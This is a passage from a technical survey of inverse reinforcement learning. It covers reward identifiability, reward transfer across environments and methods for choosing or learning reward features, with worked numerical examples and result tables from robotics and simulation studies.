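where each name stands for the reward in that state. The true rewards satisfy this equation, since 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, but so do the wrong ones, since 0.1 × 0 − 1 = −1. To single out the truth, the environment's actions must differ enough in where they lead that only a constant potential has the same expected next value under all of them.

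A different failure occurs when the reward g can depend on the action. The learner can then choose any h, set g(s,a) = log π(a | s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s), and fit the expert perfectly, even with deterministic transitions, so the division into reward and potential is arbitrary. Rawat and Rust consider state-only rewards rarely realistic in economics, where choosing an action usually costs money.

Some users of the method have adjusted their claims accordingly. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies adversarial IRL to households, with changes in consumption as the actions. It presents the learned reward as a compact summary compatible with the observed behaviour and states that it does not directly measure what households prefer.

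### The option to leave

Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, restored the meaning of g for readers of serialised fiction. Readers pay for episodes one at a time and can abandon the series at any point. Lee and colleagues set the reward for leaving to 0 and the potential of having left to 0. For the exit action, the formula for f then contains only one unknown:

log π(exit | s) = 0 + γ × 0 − h(s), so h(s) = −log π(exit | s).

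Once we know h in every state, we can calculate the reward for reading by subtraction. Suppose 20% of readers quit before episode 5, the other 80% read it, and 10% quit before episode 6. With γ = 0.9, the potentials are 1.61 and 2.30, and the reward for reading episode 5 is log 0.8 − 0.9 × 2.30 + 1.61 = −0.69. Reading this episode is worth less than its price, and people buy it mainly to reach the next one. If we used log π as the reward instead, we would conclude that readers enjoy episode 5 for its own sake.

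Lee and colleagues used neural networks to estimate rewards from the text of the chapters, then simulated other pricing schemes. They found that giving keen readers free access to weaker chapters can increase later purchases, because it keeps those readers in the series. Because the data are proprietary, the *Serialized-Content Example* in econirl's software documentation uses a synthetic version, in which two groups of readers who differ in their sensitivity to price and quality can read, wait or leave.

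The exit option works like the known-reward action in econometrics, and the result depends on the assumption that leaving is worth the same to everyone at every point in the story. Kang adds that adversarial training contributes little in this case. With deterministic transitions, a perfect discriminator yields log π(a | s), which an ordinary classifier can estimate directly. With random transitions, the mismatch between log π and h(s′) returns. This may matter for fiction, since readers do not know what the next episode contains.

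### Watching the expert in two environments

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to see how the expert behaves after the transitions have changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if their transition models differ sufficiently. At the junction, the thicker ice with p = 0.5 provides a second equation. The expert now takes the short road on 5% of trips, so it is worth 3 less than the long one:

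0.5 × (goal − ditch) + long road = 3.

Subtracting the first equation leaves 0.4 × (goal − ditch) = 4. The goal is therefore worth 10 more than the ditch, and the long road is worth −2, as it should be.

The requirement that the transitions "differ sufficiently" matters a great deal in practice. If p had fallen only to 0.89, the expert would take the short road on 71% of trips instead of 73%, and the learner would have to divide this small change in behaviour by 0.01. With 4,000 recorded trips in each condition, the typical error in the estimated difference in reward between goal and ditch would be about 5, compared with about 0.2 if p had fallen to 0.5.

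For many purposes the learner does not need the whole reward. Rawat and Rust report that Rolland, Viano and colleagues showed in 2022 that linearly independent transition matrices across the observed environments guarantee transfer even when the reward is not fully identified. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) studied approximate transfer and measured the difference between two environments by the angles between the sets of reward changes that each one leaves undetermined. In the plane of the two unknowns at the junction, the undetermined direction turns by about 21 degrees when p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but by only 0.6 degrees when it falls to 0.89. If the angle is small, both environments leave nearly the same reward changes undetermined, so the learner gains little from observing the second.

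### Choosing where to watch

A laboratory can often change a robot's surroundings easily, but every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration from a fixed list. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner knows the transition model of every environment on the list.

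The method measures how much small changes in the reward weights would alter the expert's softmax policy in each environment. If a change would not alter the policy, as with shaping, demonstrations in that environment carry no information about it. The learner first cycles through the list of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would give the most information about the weights that are still uncertain.

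After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the learned reward's loss in the worst environment on the list is at most of the order of

d* d_U / (nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal together, and d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to the information they carry. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For a learner that keeps cycling, the corresponding guarantee can have the number of environments in place of d_U, which is worse if the list is long. In an environment that is not on the list, a further loss can remain that no number of demonstrations removes, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed ones reveal.

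Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In one kind of set, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of environments. In the other, some pairs were much more alike than others. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
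|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the sets of evenly different environments, nearly all the improvement came from watching the expert in several environments, and the order hardly mattered. Actively choosing environments helped when some were nearly redundant. In the last two rows, a reward learned by ordinary IRL in a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions.

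In another test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. These mazes were still informative, because an expert who wanders at random in one shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. The cycling phase that the proofs require made the method slower in practice. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments with exact planning, and their simulated expert followed the softmax formula with a level of randomness that was given to the learner. IRL over many environments also requires finding a policy for each one, which would take a lot of computation at the scale of a real robot.

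### Estimating the reward with the new environment in view

Often there are records of what happens in the new environment but no expert demonstrations there. A hospital, for example, might have expert treatment decisions from one group of patients and ordinary records from another. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious procedure, learning the reward from the first dataset and then planning with it on the second, carries over an avoidable error. If the first stage stops before its Bellman equation holds exactly, the leftover error becomes part of the reward used for planning.

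Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together. Near the solution, this amounts to correcting the new environment's equation for the leftover error's effect on the reward. Small leftover errors then cancel to first order, but errors from estimating the transitions in either environment remain. Both procedures would find the same answer with unlimited data, and both need a known average reward in each state, such as a reward of zero for no treatment. The joint method also needs the expert's data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment, and its guarantee doesn't ensure it does better on every dataset.

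Hao and colleagues compared the procedures in a sepsis simulator with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They had 2,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment, where they changed the transitions, the discount factor and the randomness of the policy. "Joint adjustment" starts from the two-stage solution and learns a correction to it. Lower values are better in every row.

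| Average result | Two stages | Joint | Joint adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the final policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Squared error, action values in the new environment | 5.41 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| Squared error, state values in the new environment | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error, reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |

The joint methods estimated values much more accurately, but their policies were less than 2% better in this setting. That accuracy matters more to someone who wants to know how well patients would do than to someone who only wants a treatment rule. The last column shows that a learner can get good values and a good policy in the new environment from a poor estimate of the reward. Hao and colleagues trace that poor estimate to errors in the value of no treatment, which affect the recovered reward of every other treatment.

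### Predictions that do not need a unique reward

A learner with demonstrations from one environment and no other information must still choose a policy. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing approaches by how they treat the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Most methods pick one arbitrarily, which may not be the expert's. A cautious method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these rewards, but this can be too conservative and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over these rewards. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this only requires planning with the average reward.

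Averaging over the rewards that fit requires limits, because the set of such rewards is unbounded, and the choice of limits affects the result. Suppose the learner at the junction knows only the first equation. If it lets the difference between goal and ditch range evenly from 0 to 20, the average is 10 and a softmax driver takes the short road on 5% of trips when p is 0.5. If the range is 0 to 40, the average is 20 and the driver takes the short road on 0.1% of trips. Even the common choice of limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more probable in advance than others. Lazzati and Metelli propose limits that treat all policies equally, but this is also an assumption about the expert.

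Some predictions, like the differences in total reward between policies in the previous section, are the same for every reward that fits. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2021 paper by Kalouptsidi and co-authors that found important classes of such predictions. For example, suppose a toll lowers the reward for taking the short road by 1 and the ice stays the same. The two roads become equally attractive, and every reward that satisfies the first equation predicts that the expert takes each road half the time. To make this prediction, the learner only has to know the size of the toll in units of reward.

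Even a prediction under new transitions can be safe. Suppose another junction has ice that fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and a detour twice as long, which costs twice as much. The short road is then better by

−[0.2 × (goal − ditch) + 2 × long road] = 2,

because the bracket is exactly twice the left side of the first equation. The expert will take the short road on 88% of trips, and a learner can predict this without knowing how bad the ditch is. If only the ice changes, the prediction depends on a combination of rewards that the old trips did not determine, and the learner needs either a second environment or a justified assumption about one of the rewards.

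## What engineering remains once a network learns the reward?

Learning a reward without a list of features still requires assumptions about that reward. The designer chooses what the state records, the network's inputs and architecture, and the penalty that limits overfitting. Like a list of features, each choice makes some rewards easy to learn and others hard or impossible.

### Four choices that shape the reward

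An engineer still has to choose the network's inputs. Suppose a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop that stands in the same place in every demonstration. A network that receives only the gripper's position can learn to penalise that spot on the table, and the penalty stays there after somebody moves the laptop. If the engineer instead supplies the distance between gripper and laptop, the penalty moves with the laptop, but that distance is already most of a reward feature.

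Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, had to choose which measurements to use when learning features for a real robot arm. The raw state held 27 coordinates of joints and objects, plus the gripper's orientation. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations between them. The team therefore used only positions for some features and only orientations for others, which required knowing in advance which kind of measurement mattered for each feature.

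The architecture matters even when the data and inputs stay the same. In the Milton Keynes experiment, only one of three network designs distinguished passable ground from obstacles better than the hand-made map. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) examines network capacity as a possible cause of wrong rewards, along with irrelevant inputs and relevant properties that the learner cannot observe.

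Regularisation decides which of the rewards that fit the data the learner prefers. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, tested this on a grid where three groups of experts took different paths to the same goal, with far more demonstrations of one path than of the others. Deep maximum entropy IRL overfitted to the pooled demonstrations, and a standard penalty on large weights did not prevent it. Their own penalty keeps the groups separate and adds, for each group, the squared difference

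‖average features of the group − average features of the model‖².

For example, suppose one group always passes a bakery and the other never does. If the network computes a feature equal to c when a path passes the bakery, and the model's paths pass it with probability m, the penalties for the two groups add up to c²[(1 − m)² + m²]. This sum is at least c²/2 for any m, so the network can remove the penalty only by setting c to zero. A feature for reaching the goal incurs no penalty, because both groups reach it.

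Ovinnikov and colleagues also learned rewards for five simulated robots from 10 expert trajectories each, then changed the robots' body mass and trained new policies. Their penalty helped over a wide range of changes for three robots and did no harm for the other two. However, they tuned the penalty's strength for each robot based on the results, which a user who does not know the true reward could not do. Somebody also has to record which expert, or group of experts, produced each demonstration.

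No network can learn a reward that depends on information the state omits. Suppose a care robot should give medicine only after serving a meal, but the state records only its position and what it is holding. A reward that depends only on this state and the action cannot distinguish the right order from the wrong one. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards that also depend on the current and previous subtasks are strictly more expressive than rewards based on state and action alone. But adding the previous subtask to a table of rewards for 10 subtasks makes the table 10 times as large, so the learner has more to determine from the same demonstrations.

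### Features that merely accompany success

A flexible network can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, including some that have nothing to do with the goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an agent that carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success as well as being at the goal does.

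Suppose the agent starts 10 steps from the goal, the true reward is 10 for every step spent at the goal, and γ is 0.9. The recordings determine only the sum of the weights on "at the goal" and "calm water". A penalty on squared weights divides this sum equally, giving each feature a weight of 5. Standing still at the start then earns 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while walking to the goal earns 0.9¹⁰ × 10/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 35, so the agent never leaves the start.

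An IRL method that runs its own policy can correct this mistake, because the policy stops in places where the expert never stops. A learner with a fixed set of recordings can correct it only if some of them show the agent stopping in such places. But if the laptop is always next to the same person, even exploration cannot show whether the expert is avoiding the laptop or the person.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, measured how much irrelevant inputs hurt reward learning. A simulated arm handed over a mug near a person, a laptop and a table, and the state was 19 numbers. The researchers generated 242 preferences by marking each of five features, such as distance from the laptop, as desirable, undesirable or irrelevant. Each demonstration came with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".

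The comparison method was maximum entropy IRL with a neural reward that received the state and the instruction. Masked IRL also asks a large language model, a network trained to produce text, which of the 19 inputs matter for the instruction. The answer is a mask, with mⱼ = 1 for a relevant input and 0 for an irrelevant one. Training then adds a penalty for every state in the demonstrations:

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with noise added to input j) − r(s)|.

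This penalty applies whenever noise in an irrelevant input changes the reward. Hwang and colleagues scored each learned reward by how often it was higher for the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, and the method without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many to match it. Deleting the irrelevant inputs was less reliable, because a wrong mask then removed information the reward depended on.

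In an experiment on a real robot arm with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, Hwang and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant inputs after training. Masked IRL's rewards varied less than the comparison method's. When they used each reward to choose among recorded trajectories, Masked IRL's choices lost 45% less true reward than the comparison method's, or 59% less with perfect masks.

These savings depend on somebody providing an instruction with each demonstration and a state whose inputs have meaningful names. The network also learned from 40 preferences at once, so five demonstrations per preference still meant 200 in total.

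### Features taught by people

People can also show a robot what a missing feature means. In feature expansive reward learning, the robot starts with a few known features, and a person pushes the arm when its motion is wrong. The robot estimates how well its features explain the push. If some choice of weights explains it, the robot updates the weights. Otherwise it asks for *feature traces*, in which the person moves the arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance.

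The feature should decrease along each trace, so every pair of states in it provides a comparison. A trace of 31 states gives 31 × 30/2 = 465 comparisons. A network φ learns the feature by making these comparisons likely under the model

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp φ(s) / [exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)].

Further comparisons encourage equal values at the starts of all traces, and equal values at their ends. The robot then adds φ to its list of features and uses the original push to learn φ's weight.

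With an expert teacher, four traces were enough to learn simple features such as distance from the table. Bobu and colleagues then compared the method with deep maximum entropy IRL on three tasks, each with one missing feature. Their method learned rewards closer to the true ones than IRL did at every amount of data tested, up to 10 traces for their method and 10 demonstrations for IRL.

In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, giving 10 traces for each of three features. The features learned from their traces were much closer in quality to those learned from an expert's traces than to an untrained network's. Rewards that combined one of these learned features with known ones still beat deep IRL, although deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot.

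In a harder test, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, built rewards entirely from features that participants had taught. These rewards were no longer reliably better than those from deep IRL, though the mouse interface may have partly contributed to this result. In both tests the researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people would notice missing features on their own. With this method, people teach features instead of programming them, and each new feature requires more teaching.

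People cannot always name the features they care about. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. If A and B are the similar pair and C is the odd one out, training minimises

max(0, ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖² − ‖φ(A) − φ(C)‖² + α),

plus the same expression with A and B exchanged. This brings A and B closer together until C is further away by at least the margin α. A smaller amount of data about one person's preferences then trains a reward on top of φ. Bobu and colleagues used comparisons between trajectories for this step, but they expect φ to help with demonstrations too.

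For a simulated arm, 100 similarity questions were too few, but 1,000 gave better rewards than any alternative tested. In a study, 10 people each answered 100 questions, and the researchers trained one shared φ on all the answers. This φ predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network, and rewards built on it predicted each person's preferences better. φ worked about as well for people whose similarity answers were left out of training. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation, partly because participants found three-dimensional motion hard to judge on a screen. With similarity questions, many people share the work of defining features, and they only have to do it once for many rewards.

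### Representations trained on other data

A network can also learn a representation from data not labelled for the task. Guided cost learning did this when it compressed camera images before learning the cost. Because the representation is trained for a different objective, it may lose information that the reward depends on.

Bobu and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Training φ this way before asking the similarity questions helped in a small gridworld with 19 inputs but hurt on the simulated arm, where each trajectory had 2,037 inputs. Reconstruction gives the distance to the laptop no special importance among so many numbers. Training φ on other people's preferences was often worse than leaving it random, probably because φ then learned properties that happened to correlate with those preferences.

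Pretrained language models transfer more easily when they have a narrow role. Masked IRL uses a frozen text encoder to turn each instruction into numbers that rescale and shift the state inputs, so the robot does not have to learn the meaning of words from demonstrations.

Other systems use pretrained models directly as the reward. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that score a video by its similarity to a written goal, or by the likelihood a video model assigns it. These methods need no new reward model, but Lee and colleagues object that the scores are too coarse to guide fine movements, because different failures can look equally similar to the goal.

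Even a large pretrained model may need many demonstrations. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) trained GAIL on BabyAI, a set of grid mazes with written goals. The discriminator was a pretrained vision-language model with half a billion parameters, given 2,000 expert trajectories per task. An agent trained on many tasks together succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. Pretraining reduces the data users must collect, but someone still has to choose a suitable model and check what it leaves out.

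### Rewards written as code

GRACE itself replaces the reward network with a short computer program. Gradient descent cannot adjust a program in the way it adjusts a network's weights, so GRACE uses evolutionary search:

1. A language model examines expert states and states from a random policy, and writes several Python functions that take a state and return a reward.
2. GRACE scores each function r by how well it separates expert states from the others, using the discriminator from adversarial IRL with r as the learned score.
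3. It selects functions to modify, with better ones more likely to be chosen, and gives the language model their code and the states they score badly.
4. The language model rewrites the functions, and GRACE keeps the best of the old and new ones. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. If necessary, it trains an agent on the best function, adds the agent's states to the negative examples, and searches again.

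The last step can expose a feature like calm water, because an agent that exploits it produces new counterexamples.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated robots from the MuJoCo suite. The table gives average returns under the true reward. The two numbers for GRACE are for runs with two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder.

| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 trajectories | Adversarial IRL, 200 trajectories |
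|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 / 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 / 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 / 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 / 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did worse than the networks on the humanoid, which has the largest state. Sapora and colleagues suggest that language models handle long lists of numbers poorly. For each robot, GRACE used about 2,000 calls to a language model and 10 rounds of new data from trained agents.

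On BabyAI, GRACE needed only eight expert trajectories per task and no further data from agents. The table shows the trained agents' success rates in per cent.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| Open two doors | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79 | 35 | 20 |
| Many tasks together | 95 | 92 | 31 |

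Sapora and colleagues created the tasks marked "new" so that they could not have appeared in the language model's training data. On one of these, even the true reward produced little success. On the other, GRACE fell far short of the true reward, although its reward function separated expert states from the rest perfectly. A reward can therefore classify the recorded states correctly and still give an agent too little guidance. For the two-door task, the researchers had to prompt the language model for a reward that rises steadily along the expert's path.

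They also used 28 human demonstrations of timer and stopwatch tasks on an Android phone, split between training and testing. The resulting function again separated successful examples from negative ones, but the negative ones came from other apps, so a function could separate many of them just by recognising the Clock app. Better evidence comes from agents trained on such rewards to carry out three clock tasks in the AndroidWorld simulator.

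Omissions in a reward are easier to find when it is written as code. A program for the icy junction might return 10 at the goal and −2 on the long road. A reader can see that it has no line for the ditch and add one, but would find the same gap hard to spot in a network. GRACE's programs also reused functions across tasks, such as one that finds the agent's position. But readable code does not resolve the ambiguity in the demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues chose the discriminator to make rewards transferable, but their version leaves out the separate potential that Fu and colleagues' proof relies on.

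With GRACE, people no longer have to write features, but they still decide what the program can read and which states count as positive examples. The phone rewards use a structured description of the screen instead of its pixels, which Sapora and colleagues think networks handle better. In BabyAI, only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as a positive example.

If a written instruction is available, a language model can write reward code without any demonstrations. Eureka, an earlier system, trains agents on candidate rewards and revises the code according to their numerical scores. Lee and colleagues report that a humanoid robot told to push a package gently learned to throw it to the target. Their own system shows videos of the agent to a vision-language model, which identifies what went wrong and revises the code. The resulting behaviour followed the instructions more closely,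 although this was judged by another GPT model. The approach requires a lot of simulation, with 50 million training steps allotted for the tabletop tasks.

### Editing the feature list in plain language

The newest approach, FLEX, returns to a linear reward with a short list of features, but lets people change the list by talking to the robot (*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, 2026). If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, generalise that feature to all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. The model also writes the code that computes each feature. Maximum entropy IRL then learns the weights from demonstrations.

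In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. A method that only adds features fell to 0.59 in some scenarios. One that starts with an exhaustive list and only removes features fell to 0.43, and a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step fell to 0.64.

Twelve people then typed five successive corrections for each of three methods. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the method that only adds features and the one that only removes them. FLEX also learned the intended rewards from their corrections combined with expert demonstrations recorded on a real arm. But participants saw the desired trajectory next to the robot's own, which made the missing feature easier to notice than it would be at home.

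FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, so it can fail when a preference is unusual. It also uses language only to choose features. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot does not learn from these words to give distance a larger weight. Human effort moves from programming to noticing mistakes and describing them.

### The case for choosing features by hand

A correct list of features greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. In the expert version of their experiment on building rewards from scratch, Bobu and colleagues taught three features with 30 traces, then combined them using three demonstrations. Deep IRL learned a less accurate reward from 30 demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward on randomly generated features did even worse, so the benefit came from having the right features and not simply from having fewer weights.

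A reward with few weights is also easier to check. If a robot's reward gives the distance to the laptop the wrong sign, a user can see and correct it. But this works only if the features can vary independently. In the water example, a weight of 5 on calm water would be easy to read, but someone would have to realise that the recordings could not distinguish it from a weight on the goal.

The main risk of choosing features by hand is leaving one out, as the table tennis list did with spin. A robot can sometimes detect a missing feature because no choice of weights explains a correction, but this check misses a wrong feature that fits the data. Hand-chosen features therefore make most sense where people already understand the task and demonstrations are hard to collect. In Google Maps, where engineers had chosen the inputs well, the neural network matched only slightly more trips than the linear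 reward. For raw laser scans or images, nobody can write an adequate list, so a network has to find at least some of the features.
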